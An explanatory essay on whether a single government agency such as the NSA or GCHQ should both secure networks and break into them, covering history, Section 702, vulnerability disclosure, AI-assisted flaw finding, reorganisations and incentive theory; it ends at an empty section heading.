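# When one government agency both secures networks and spies on them with AI

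## How one agency came to hold both missions, and where they collide

In several countries, a single government agency has a dual mandate both to protect computer networks and to break into them to gather intelligence. The best-known are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. The security mission is to protect government systems, and some private ones, by giving advice, setting standards, monitoring systems and fixing flaws. The surveillance mission is to collect and analyse other people's communications and data, often by breaking into the systems that hold them.

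The surveillance mission consists largely of signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, such as radar emissions. Encryption makes this harder by scrambling a message with a secret key, so that an interceptor without the key cannot read it. An intelligence service that cannot break the encryption itself usually looks for a mistake in the software at one end of the conversation. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and for which no patch (repaired code that users install) exists. An exploit is the code or technique that uses a flaw to break into a system. A back door is a hidden weakness, usually planted, that lets anyone who knows of it bypass a system's protection.

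### Why the codebreakers became codemakers

One agency came to hold both missions partly because people who break ciphers know how ciphers fail, and a government has few such people. But their knowledge does not automatically make the government's own communications more secure. GCHQ's *The birth of Signals Intelligence* describes how the Admiralty and the War Office were both reading German messages by the end of 1914, the Admiralty with the help of a codebook that the Russian navy had found on a German cruiser. According to GCHQ, this success had no immediate effect on the security of Britain's naval and army communications.

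In 1919 the British government gave both tasks to a body of about 50 staff, the Government Code and Cypher School, the forerunner of GCHQ. Its public remit was to protect British codes, but it also secretly studied the ciphers of foreign powers, according to History Today's *Beyond Bletchley*.

Britain later tried separating the two missions by setting up a body solely for communications security, which Aldrich, a historian of British intelligence, counts as a little-known fourth British secret service. The National Archives date the separation from 1954 to 1969, when the government folded the body back into GCHQ. Throughout those years the security body relied on GCHQ and an associated unit for advice, and it did not produce the code and cipher material that departments used, so it is a poor test of what real separation would do. Since 1994 British law has listed both functions in the same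 section of one statute, which allows GCHQ to monitor or interfere with signals and equipment and to advise on cryptography and the protection of information.

In the United States the two kinds of work also began side by side. Howe's *The Early History of NSA*, written for the agency's own staff, traces the navy's first codebreaking unit to a "Research Desk" inside the section that handled the navy's own codes. William Friedman, who built up the army's equivalent in the 1930s, both made and broke ciphers. But the missions were joined at the national level because of the defence budget. After the Second World War the army and the navy kept separate codebreaking organisations, and in 1948 the new air force began a third, just when the administration wanted to cut spending. The Secretary of Defense had a board draw up a merger plan, which only the army liked. The air force changed sides in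 1949, and that May the Secretary overrode the navy and ordered a single agency, soon named the Armed Forces Security Agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then wrote both interception and protection into its charter "from motives of economy and efficiency". Until then the services had coordinated the protection of their communications through separate channels.

The new agency lasted three years. A review committee found that the services were still duplicating one another's work, and in October 1952 President Truman and the National Security Council replaced the agency with the NSA, which had the same resources and a different charter, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Truman's order, which the NSA has published as the *Truman Memorandum*, made it responsible for communications intelligence. The NSA also took over its predecessor's security mission, on what Howe calls an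 interim basis. That arrangement remained provisional until April 1957, when the National Security Council declared communications security a national responsibility. The Secretary of Defense then delegated the task to the NSA's director.

The American dual mandate began as a way to save money, when its two missions conflicted little. Armies and foreign ministries then relied mostly on cipher machines built for them. A weakness in a Soviet system rarely endangered an American one, so the NSA could attack Soviet systems and strengthen American ones without contradiction. Now a foreign ministry and an American arms manufacturer may run the same mail program on the same operating system, and a flaw that lets the NSA spy on the ministry can also let a rival intelligence service into the manufacturer's network.

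The legal basis has meanwhile grown stronger. A 1990 directive made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of the government's most sensitive systems, according to *National Authority*, a page from the NSA's NIETP training programme. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced that directive. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* describes the director's powers under the memorandum. The director may issue emergency orders to the heads of other agencies when a threat or vulnerability seriously endangers "national security systems", which process classified information or directly support military and intelligence work. The director is also the government's authority on the cryptography that protects these systems. The director can therefore order a department to fix a vulnerability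 while heading the agency with the most reason to leave some unfixed.

### Collection through companies: Section 702

The NSA can obtain some communications without breaking into networks. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. No judge approves the individual targets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected. A special court reviews the rules and can approve a programme for up to a year, and the government then directs the companies to assist.

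*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) gives the official estimate for 2025 as 349,823 targets. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) defines a target as a person, a group or a foreign power that uses a "selector" such as an email address or telephone number, so the figure is not quite a count of people. The agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect what Americans write to the targets, and the main dispute about the law is whether officials should need a warrant to search that material. In a one-page summary, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the intelligence agencies point out that an independent team reviews the targeting decisions, and that each year the special court checks the rules for searching against the Fourth Amendment, which forbids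 unreasonable searches. A warrant requirement would also put each search for an American's messages before a judge.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the court approved a year's programme in March and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027 and describes Congress as still divided over renewal in late November. Without renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Renewal matters greatly for the surveillance mission because, by the government's figure, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the section (Michigan Public, 2026).

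The NSA's two missions involve some of the same companies. The government can order large communications and cloud companies to hand over their foreign customers' messages, and these companies are also among those whose knowledge of attacks and flaws the NSA's defenders most need.

### One flaw, four decisions

The missions conflict in four decisions: what to do with a software flaw, what to advise about encryption, how to use data the agency receives for defence, and how to treat an AI model that can hack. An invented case involves all four.

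Suppose an NSA researcher discovers that a widely used mail server program mishandles overlong entries in one header field of incoming messages. Anyone who sends a message with such an entry can run commands on the server and read every mailbox on it, even if nobody opens the message. The program's maker doesn't know about the flaw. The program's users include a foreign defence ministry, an American company that builds submarine parts, some hospitals, and several thousand town councils and small firms.

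Officials on the surveillance side want to withhold the flaw, keeping it secret for intelligence use. They would write an exploit, test it on a copy of the server and use it sparingly against the ministry, because each use risks someone noticing the strange message and working out what it does. They want to read the ministry's correspondence, perhaps in the weeks before a war. Officials on the security side want to disclose the flaw to the maker, wait for the patch and press everyone to install it. They fear rediscovery, which is when someone else finds the flaw while the agency is keeping it secret. If a foreign service or a criminal gang finds it, the submarine company and the hospitals have no patch to install and no reason to suspect that they need one.

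A compromise is hard to construct. The maker cannot fix the company's copy and leave the ministry's broken. The NSA could quietly give friendly networks a filter that blocks overlong headers, but anyone who obtained the filter could use it to find the flaw, and the town councils would never receive it. The agency could use the flaw for six months and then disclose it, but everyone else would be exposed during that time. Disclosure is also risky, because attackers compare the old program with the patched one to find the flaw, then target owners who have not yet updated. The United States government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

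The NSA describes its security mission as protecting national security systems, with a focus on the defence industry. That description covers the submarine company but not the hospitals. Even an official who weighed the agency's two missions fairly, but considered nothing else, would give full weight to the ministry's mail and almost none to the risk to the hospitals.

The maker of the mail program, unaware of the flaw, asks the NSA how it should encrypt stored messages. The most secure choice is to use the strongest tested method and switch it on for everyone. But that would also protect the ministry's messages, and the agency could lose a source of intelligence. Surveillance officials would benefit if the agency recommended a method with a back door or kept silent about a weakness it had noticed. They would also benefit from exceptional access, an openly required means for the state to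 read data that would otherwise be encrypted against it. Even if the agency gives its best advice, the maker has to decide whether to believe it, since the people best able to spot a subtle weakness work for the agency that would benefit from one. A company that distrusts sound advice may choose a worse method.

Some months later an intruder gets into the submarine company by another route. The company sends the NSA its server logs and copies of the hostile messages. Security analysts use them to identify the intruder and warn other firms. The same logs show who wrote to whom, including engineers and officials abroad whose addresses could serve as selectors for surveillance. If the agency may use the logs only for defence, it gives up leads it already has. If it may use them for anything, the company's lawyers will notice, and the company may send less next time, or send it late.

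Finally, an AI developer lets the NSA test a new model before release. A tester has the model examine the mail server, and it finds the header flaw in an afternoon. The security side concludes that the flaw will not stay secret, because thousands of people can repeat the search once the model is out. Its officials would want to tell the server's maker at once and have the developer give defenders early access to the model. Their colleagues in surveillance could use the model to find many more such flaws, and it is most useful to them while few others have it. Both groups might therefore ask the developer to delay the release, one so that defenders can fix flaws first and the other so that it can keep exploiting them, and the two requests would look the same to outsiders.

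This last decision is the newest. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* describes a June 2026 executive order that directs national security agencies to create classified tests of AI systems' hacking ability. It also calls for a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

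AI also affects the older decisions, because it speeds up work on both sides of the agency. Models that find software flaws faster give the NSA more flaws to repair and more to exploit, but they also help everyone else who is looking for them. Models also sort intercepted data faster. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in Washington that analysts would soon use AI to evaluate scattered information "much more quickly" than with present methods, which can take days or weeks. According to Defense One, his directorate works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, so the two missions meet within one directorate as well as in the director's office.

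People disagree about how to handle these collisions. Some would keep both missions in one agency, arguing that attackers and defenders need the same scarce knowledge and learn from each other. Others would give the missions to separate agencies, so that nobody responsible for protecting a network reports to a superior who benefits from its weakness. A third group would keep the missions together but give officials with other interests a say in the hardest choices through a binding procedure.

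## The case for keeping both missions in one agency

Supporters of a single agency start from the fact that breaking into a network takes much the same knowledge as protecting one. In the invented mail server case, the NSA researcher had to read the program's code, guess where its programmers had been careless, and test the guess until the server malfunctioned. An attacker would then write an exploit and a defender would write a patch, but both need to know which header field fails and what the server's logs look like when it does. The researcher can tell them in a minute, while a defender starting from nothing might need weeks and might protect the wrong field.

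Few people can do this work, and companies often pay them better than governments do. Splitting the NSA would leave each half with fewer of them, or force a new defensive agency to compete for the same recruits. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024, said at a conference in October 2026 that the government's national security workforce has an average age of 47, that a tenth of it is under 30, and that 13.5 per cent could retire immediately (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Those figures cover far more than hackers, so they give only a rough idea of the shortage. An agency with both missions can at least offer recruits the chance to break into foreign governments' systems, which no company can lawfully do, and can move them to defence later.

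AI may weaken this argument. If a model can find the header flaw in an afternoon, a purely defensive agency could buy much of the skill it would once have had to recruit. The NSA has used Anthropic's Mythos model on its own networks. People with the same training as before still have to choose what the model examines and tell serious flaws from harmless ones, but an agency might need fewer of them, which would make a second agency cheaper to staff.

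Supporters also argue that defenders protect networks better when they know how adversaries break in. A defender inside a network sees an odd login or a file in the wrong place. Signals intelligence on the same intrusion can reveal the intruders' list of targets and the tools they have not yet used. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, described a related example to the Senate from US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, which he leads along with the NSA. In 2025, its teams carried out more than two dozen missions to hunt for intruders on other countries' networks, at those countries' invitation. These missions frequently lead to the public release of malware samples, which any security company can study.

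The last argument is that a single agency can settle disputes faster. Nakasone cited data from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders took hours in 2018 to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network, but an average of 29 minutes by 2025. If two agencies disagree about whether to warn a victim or keep watching the intruder, they may have to take the dispute up two hierarchies to the White House, whereas the director of a single agency can settle it.

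### NSA21 and the directorate that followed

For years the NSA carried out both missions with separate staffs. Under a structure dating from 2000, its interceptors and hackers worked in a Signals Intelligence Directorate and its defenders in an Information Assurance Directorate. Michael Rogers, then the director, complained in January 2016 that the agency had made "two cylinders of excellence" and built "walls of granite between them", the South China Morning Post reported.

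The next month he announced a two-year reorganisation called NSA21. According to Electrospaces (2023), a website about signals intelligence, the operational parts of the two directorates went into a single Directorate of Operations, and the rest of the defensive side joined the old Technology Directorate in a new Capabilities Directorate. This left the defenders without a directorate of their own. In cyber work, attackers and defenders were now "playing together for the first time", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*.

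The official reasons for the merger were vague. The NSA (2016) mentioned "asymmetric threats", the rapid evolution of global networks and growing demand for its services, and it promised that both core missions would stay the same. It did not explain how the merger would help anyone defend a network. The politicians who supported the plan had a clearer reason. As Fortune (2016) summarised it, staff who hack foreign organisations could more easily swap information with staff who protect American ones. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told the Washington Post that a flaw to patch at home is often an opportunity to collect abroad. He meant this as a reason to merge, but it also describes the conflict between the missions, because sharing knowledge of a flaw doesn't settle whether to patch it or exploit it.

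Volz (2016) pointed out in *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations* that the merger went against a presidential panel's 2013 recommendation that the NSA do only foreign intelligence. Marcy Wheeler, on her blog emptywheel (2016), objected to the phrase "enhancing cybersecurity" in the announcement. She thought the agency's ideal would be to decide alone who gets to use certain cyber tools, which differs from making everyone secure.

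Three years later the NSA gave defence its own directorate again. Nakasone announced the Cybersecurity Directorate in July 2019, and it began work that October under Anne Neuberger, who reported directly to him. Pittore (2019) wrote in *FAQ*, the agency's own account of the change, that it would "reinvigorate our white hat mission". White hats are hackers who look for flaws to get them fixed.

An agency doesn't need to reinvigorate a thriving mission, so the phrase reads like an admission that NSA21 had harmed defence. Kevin McLaughlin, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told The Cipher Brief that the new directorate put all the NSA's cybersecurity resources under one senior leader and raised the function to the director's level, which suggests that the resources had been scattered and the function had ranked lower. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*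 (Matishak, 2026) reports that current and former officials now consider NSA21 a failure that created more bureaucratic confusion.

But as Matishak reports it, the officials' complaint is about confusion in general, not defence in particular. The 2019 reform also didn't rebuild the granite walls. Pittore says the directorate "unifies" foreign intelligence and cyberdefence, and Neuberger had previously been deputy director of Operations, the merged directorate. Nakasone seems to have concluded that defence needs its own leader, with direct access to the director and with intelligence staff still close by. That is a real retreat from the idea that mixing the staff would be enough, but it is not a concession that defence belongs in another agency. A critic could fairly reply that the new leader still answered to a director who was also responsible for spying.

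The NSA is now reorganising again. In September 2026 its director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff that the existing directorates would give way to five "mission centers", each with its own chief: China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources expect the elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, to go under global intelligence. If so, the agency's best attackers and its defenders will work in separate units, as they did before 2016. The sources expect all five centres to be fully working by January. Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carries it out. The NSA has now tried putting attackers and defenders in one unit and in two, but neither Nakasone nor Matishak's sources mention any finding about which works better.

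### What intelligence has done for defenders

The best-known public example dates from January 2020, three months after the Cybersecurity Directorate opened. The NSA had found a serious flaw in Windows (CVE-2020-0601) and reported it to Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 January.

The flaw affected how Windows 10 and some Windows server versions checked digital certificates, which show who runs a website or wrote a program. A certificate contains a public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can sign things in its owner's name. In the elliptic-curve cryptography that many certificates use, the private key is a large secret number and the public key is a point on a curve. The owner calculates the public key by "multiplying" an agreed starting point by the private key. Anyone can do this kind of multiplication, but nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the public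 key to the private key.

Windows checked that the public key in a certificate matched a trusted authority's, but not that the starting point did. An attacker could copy the authority's public key, pick any number as a private key, and calculate a starting point that made the two match. The easiest choice was the public key itself as the starting point and 1 as the private key. Windows would then accept the attacker's signature as the authority's. Malicious software could pass as a trusted company's product, and an attacker between a user and a website could read their encrypted traffic. Outside researchers published working exploits within two days of the patch.

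The NSA gave up a potentially useful spying tool when it disclosed the flaw. Neuberger said the agency had never before let Microsoft credit it publicly for a discovery. Finding the flaw took deep knowledge of cryptography and of how software goes wrong, a combination that supporters of a single agency say is scarce. But this is a single case that the NSA chose to publicise. The Pentagon's own computers ran Windows 10, so the agency had a strong defensive reason to disclose the flaw, whatever its spies might have preferred. The case also doesn't show whether a separate defensive agency with equally good cryptographers would have found the flaw.

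Section 702 is the other main source of evidence. FBI analysts can search foreign hackers' intercepted messages for identifiers belonging to American companies, such as network addresses, to learn which companies the hackers have attacked or plan to attack. They can then warn the victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that in 2021 about 1.9 million of the FBI's search terms related to potential victims of foreign attempts to compromise critical infrastructure. In 2023 then FBI director Christopher Wray told Congress that 97 per cent of the bureau's raw technical reporting on hostile cyber actors in the first half of that year had come from Section 702. Rudd told the Senate in April 2026, without giving figures, that the section is one of Cyber Command's primary sources for countering threats such as ransomware and that it has no substitute.

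All three officials or offices use the law or oversee its use, and they made these statements to legislators who decide whether to keep it. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the underlying reports are secret. The figures also do not measure the benefit to victims. A count of search terms does not show how many companies the FBI warned or how many of those warnings arrived before the damage, and a share of reporting does not show how much the reporting mattered. Still, reading hackers' messages probably helps identify their victims, and even a modest number of timely warnings could be valuable.

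These figures support the claim that surveillance helps defence, but they are weaker evidence that one agency must do both, because the FBI, a separate agency, searched the material and warned the victims.

### Whether agencies could simply share

Opponents of the dual mandate conclude that the spies can pass on what they learn. American agencies already do this. Rudd said Cyber Command shares insights with the FBI and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps protect government and private networks. He also said the command's voluntary exchange with more than a hundred companies has helped network owners close vulnerabilities and remove intruders.

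Supporters of a single agency reply that much useful information is lost when one agency passes intelligence to another. Suppose NSA analysts secretly watch a server that a foreign hacking group rents, and see it send commands to a machine inside an American water company. If the defenders belong to another agency, the analysts write a report and take out whatever might reveal that they are watching the server. The office responsible for that access approves the text. The defenders receive a network address and advice to look for connections to it. The company finds and blocks the connection, but the hackers log in again that evening from a new address because nobody has told the company which employee's account they were using. The report left out the account because that detail could only have come from the server.

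The defenders could ask for more, but their request has to go back through the same channels, and they may not know what to ask for. A defender inside the NSA with the right clearance could read the traffic, spot the account name and see why it matters. She could also find separate evidence of it, perhaps a strange login time in the company's own records, so that the warning would not reveal the source. Secrecy is important to defenders as well as spies, because if the hackers realise that someone is watching their server, they will abandon it and the next victim will get no warning.

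This reply is persuasive about detail and secrecy but weaker on speed. When intruders need only 29 minutes, even a single agency has little time to interpret an intercept, clear a warning for release and reach a water company whose staff have no security clearance. That last step would be just as slow whichever agency took it. A single agency can save the most time on networks that the government runs or can give orders about, such as military systems.

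Putting people in one agency also doesn't ensure that they talk. The "walls of granite" Rogers described stood inside the NSA, between two directorates with the same boss. Intelligence agencies restrict secret material to people who need it for their work, and even close colleagues may not qualify. A separate defensive agency could place its own cleared staff at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, where they could read the same traffic. The advantage of a single agency is therefore only what colleagues gain over such visitors. They probably do gain something, since visitors depend on their hosts' goodwill, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. Britain has instead placed its public-facing National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ.

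### One officer for the NSA and Cyber Command

Supporters make a similar argument for having one officer lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, which officials call the "dual hat". The dual hat is separate from the dual mandate, because the NSA would have both its missions even if Cyber Command did not exist. Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's networks and supports military commanders with cyber operations, including in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president. When it began in 2010, it relied on the NSA for staff and infrastructure, and officials expected the shared leadership to be temporary, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026), but the arrangement is still in place.

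The NSA and Cyber Command often want different things from access to the same network. The NSA may have spent two years secretly getting into an adversary's military network and want to keep collecting intelligence from it. Cyber Command may want to shut the network down on the first night of a conflict, which would probably reveal the access and end it. One officer in charge of both can weigh the lost intelligence against the military gain and decide, whereas two officers would have to negotiate or appeal to the Secretary of Defense. Rudd told senators that the joint post lets him make and carry out decisions "at the speed of war".

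DefenseScoop reports two objections to the dual hat. One is that nobody should be in charge of two such powerful organisations at once, and the other is that open military operations could conflict with the NSA's need for secrecy. Supporters could answer that the conflict would exist anyway and that somebody has to resolve it. But the dual hat is less helpful to the NSA's defensive staff outside the military networks that Cyber Command protects. It also gives the director further demands to meet besides spying and defence. According to Matishak's sources, the 2026 reorganisation is meant to get intelligence to battlefields faster, and a director with that priority may have less time for securing civilian systems.

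Presidents and their advisers have considered splitting the post several times. Officials reportedly drew up a plan during Trump's first term, and members of Congress immediately attacked it. His transition advisers were working on another in 2024. Congress then made a split harder. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" of Cyber Command's commander, as quoted by TechRadar. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* describes this as effectively preserving the dual hat. The quoted words protect the commander's powers but don't mention the NSA, so a president who wanted to appoint two people might dispute that reading.

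The post had no permanent holder for almost a year after Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025. At his confirmation hearing in January 2026, Rudd called the arrangement "a very effective construct" but promised to keep reviewing it, MeriTalk reported. The Senate confirmed him to both jobs in March by 71 votes to 29 (SecurityWeek, *Senate Confirms Joshua Rudd to Lead NSA and US Cyber Command*). *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June a Senate committee rejected an amendment to create a separate military service for cyber operations under the Army. The committee did advance other provisions that examine Cyber Command's role and resources. Rudd still leads both organisations in late 2026. When he announced the NSA's new mission centres, it was still unclear how they would change the agency's relationship with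 Cyber Command.

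## The case for giving the missions to separate agencies

People who want separate agencies mostly accept that attackers and defenders learn from each other, but they worry that defence suffers when the person in charge of it also runs a spy service. A director's superiors can see good intelligence more easily than good defence. If the NSA reads the foreign ministry's mail and learns its negotiating position, the president may hear of it the next morning. But if the NSA persuades the maker to patch the mail server, and this keeps a criminal gang out of the hospitals, there is no event to report. A director with one more good mathematician to place therefore gains more by assigning that person to collection. Over the years the agency's effort drifts towards intelligence, even if nobody is cynical. When one side wants to exploit a flaw and the other wants to fix it, the director who decides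 answers to superiors who have mostly rewarded exploitation.

The President's Review Group, which Barack Obama appointed in August 2013 after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance, noticed the same imbalance. It wrote that a successful intrusion produces intelligence that senior managers see, while day-to-day defence offers "fewer opportunities for dramatic success". emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) quotes a newspaper report that the NSA's defensive directorate had about 3,000 people and its intelligence arm about eight times as many. This ratio fits the group's account, but it is weak evidence of neglect because intercepting foreign communications around the world may take more people than protecting a government's own.

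### Why effort follows what superiors can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this kind of worry mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected teachers paid by scores to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which standard exams measure badly. The usual economic model of employment could not represent this objection because it included only one task.

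In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only an imperfect measure of each. Suppose the tasks are collection and defence, and the employee finds an hour of either equally burdensome. The employer pays *a* per measured unit of collection and *b* per measured unit of defence. The employee will put each extra hour into the task with the higher rate, so if *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, defence gets no attention. An employer who wants both has to make the rates equal.

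Equal rates are expensive when one task is hard to measure. Measurement errors make pay depend partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate the employee for that risk. In the model this costs ½*r*(*a*²*s* + *b*²*u*), where *r* is the employee's dislike of risk and *s* and *u* are the variances of the errors in measuring collection and defence. Take *r* = 1 and set both rates at 2. If the variance is 1 for collection and 25 for defence, collection adds 2 to the cost and defence adds 50. The employer could save money by lowering the defence rate, *b*, but would then have to lower the collection rate, *a*, as well, or the employee would put no effort into defence. If defence is hard enough to measure, the best contract is a flat wage that rewards neither task, provided the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

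The employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when either of two employees can do each task, one should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. The economic case for separate agencies is that the employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest.

The proof assumes that employers can separate tasks, which is not always possible. It also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, as supporters of a single agency believe attack and defence do. In the model's solution, the employee with the measurable tasks gets stronger incentives and works harder. By the same logic, a spy agency without defensive duties would spy harder. This helps if divided attention was the only problem, but it makes things worse if spying harder means leaving more hospital mail servers unpatched.

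Congress and presidents can reward government agencies with bigger budgets and wider powers, or punish them with unpleasant hearings. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies therefore tend to underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber, which is easy to count, while also protecting rare animals, which are hard to count. The argument applies even to honest officials who want exactly what Congress wants, because they will neglect the less measurable goals if Congress can only give them credit for what it observes.

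Biber also considers whether the Forest Service was simply obeying Congress, which kept asking for more timber and may have been content for wildlife to come second. A president might likewise prefer intelligence, knowing that security would suffer. The agency's drift toward intelligence would then be an elected government's choice, and splitting the agency would frustrate that choice. Supporters of separation can reply that a president who sees the intelligence every morning but rarely sees the security losses isn't making a well-informed choice.

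### When an agency withholds a flaw

Even an agency that funds both missions generously can make the wrong decision about a particular flaw. Let V be the value of the intelligence the agency expects from keeping the flaw secret. Let L be the loss the public can expect because the flaw stays open, minus any harm that disclosure would cause when attackers study the patch. L includes losses to the hospitals and the town councils as well as the submarine company. The agency withholds the flaw if V is greater than w times L, where w is the weight it gives to defence. An agency with w = 1 counts a loss to the public as fully as a gain in intelligence.

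Suppose the mail server flaw has V = 10 and L = 15, measured in the same unit. An agency with w = 1 compares 10 with 15 and discloses the flaw. An agency with w = 0.5 compares 10 with 7.5 and withholds it, which leaves the country 5 units worse off than disclosure would. The decision changes at w = V/L, which here is two-thirds.

The agency with w = 0.5 makes the wrong decision only when V is less than L but more than half of L, which for this flaw means losses between 10 and 20. Both agencies would correctly withhold the flaw if L were 8 and disclose it if L were 30.

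An agency's overall rate of disclosure is therefore weak evidence of its weight. In November 2015 the NSA told Reuters that it informed American technology firms of serious flaws more than 90 per cent of the time, Volz reported, though it did not say how quickly. An agency with w = 0.5 could reach that figure if most of the flaws it found had little intelligence value. An agency's decisions about flaws that are both valuable for intelligence and dangerous to leave open would reveal its weight, but the NSA keeps those decisions secret.

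The weight can also be low because the hospitals fall outside the NSA's security mission. A separate defensive agency would correct this only if its mission covered them.

### What the 2013 panel proposed, and why the government declined

The President's Review Group wanted the NSA to be a foreign intelligence organisation and little else. It doubted that a nation "writing on a blank slate" would create the NSA as it existed. It recommended that the Senate confirm the NSA's director, that civilians be eligible for the job, and that someone else lead Cyber Command. It also recommended turning the Information Assurance Directorate, then the NSA's defensive arm, into a separate agency. According to the White House (2013) summary, published on 18 December, the new agency would have stayed within the Department of Defense and reported to the cyber policy staff in the Secretary's office. The panel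 would have preferred to make the directorate the core of the Department of Homeland Security's cyber work, but it expected Congress to resist moving the money out of the defence budget.

The panel feared that staff who find a way into a system may be reluctant to see anyone patch it. It thought this conflict had grown because the military now shares so much software with civilians. The armed forces can fix a weakness in their own systems by secret order and still exploit it elsewhere, but nobody can give secret orders to thousands of civilian owners, and a warning that reaches all of them will usually reach the adversary too. The panel also heard from outside experts who doubted that the NSA was committed to defence, and it hoped a new agency would win back their trust. It agreed that attackers and defenders must keep sharing what they know, but believed they could do so from separate agencies.

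The White House rejected one of these proposals before the panel had formally delivered its report. On 13 December, the day after details leaked to newspapers, a spokeswoman said that one officer would continue to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. In *White House Refuses to Split NSA, CYBERCOM*, Carney (2013) reports her reasoning that two leaders would need "elaborate procedures" to coordinate and that the two organisations might duplicate each other's capabilities.

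Those reasons concerned only the shared leader. Obama also decided to leave the defensive directorate in the NSA, and Michael Rogers, his nominee for director, defended that decision in written replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Questions for Vice Admiral Michael S. Rogers, USN* (2014). Rogers argued that the same mathematicians and engineers could serve both missions and that making and breaking codes were "two sides of the same coin". A new agency would have to build its own infrastructure and expertise, which he thought too costly when money was short.

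These arguments about skill and cost don't address the panel's point about visibility. A director could have excellent, inexpensive staff and still get more credit for intelligence than for prevention. On the conflict of interest, Rogers told the committee that the NSA's default was to disclose flaws in products that the United States and its allies use, and that staff from both missions took part in these decisions. He was seeking to run the agency, so his statement is limited evidence of how heavily it weighed defence. But if defensive staff did influence these decisions, separating the missions could end that influence.

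Obama later changed his mind about the shared leader. In December 2016, he said that Cyber Command and the NSA "should have separate leaders" (Edwards, 2016, *Obama Moves to End ‘Dual-Hat’ Leadership of Cybercom, NSA*). The Record reported that the second Trump administration had decided against a split for the foreseeable future. When the NSA announced the NSA21 merger, Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on the panel, said he hoped the agency would explain how it would keep rebuilding trust with the private sector.

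### Two agencies that the United States did break up

The Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear technology and regulated its safety. Critics said the first job made it bad at the second. In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to what became the Department of Energy, as Biber recounts. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. By October 2011 the department had divided leasing, revenue and safety among three bodies.

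Both cases fit the multitask argument well, because royalties and new reactors are easy to measure, while nobody can count the blowouts and meltdowns that inspectors prevented. It is harder to tell whether the splits worked. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened, and a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator. Large oil spills are too rare for the record since 2010 to prove much. Federal regulators that also have other purposes generally tend to perform worse, but keeping the functions together is sometimes still better than dividing them.

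The analogy is weakest on enforcement powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can send inspectors into a power station and refuse it a licence, but the President's Review Group did not propose giving its new defensive agency the power to inspect the NSA's collection of flaws or order the NSA to disclose one. A closer parallel is the plants that made material for bombs. After the 1974 split, they stayed with the development side, which went on supervising its own safety, often in secret. Congress added an outside safety board in 1988, but it can only make recommendations.

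Biber thinks splitting agencies will solve few conflicts of this kind. Separate agencies with interdependent goals have to coordinate, and whoever coordinates them takes on the original conflict. Under the panel's plan, the coordinator would often have been the Secretary of Defense, since the NSA and the new agency would both have belonged to the Defense Department. The Secretary would have more reason than the NSA's director to care about military networks in general, but would also be one of the main readers of the NSA's intelligence.

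### What a separate defender might never learn

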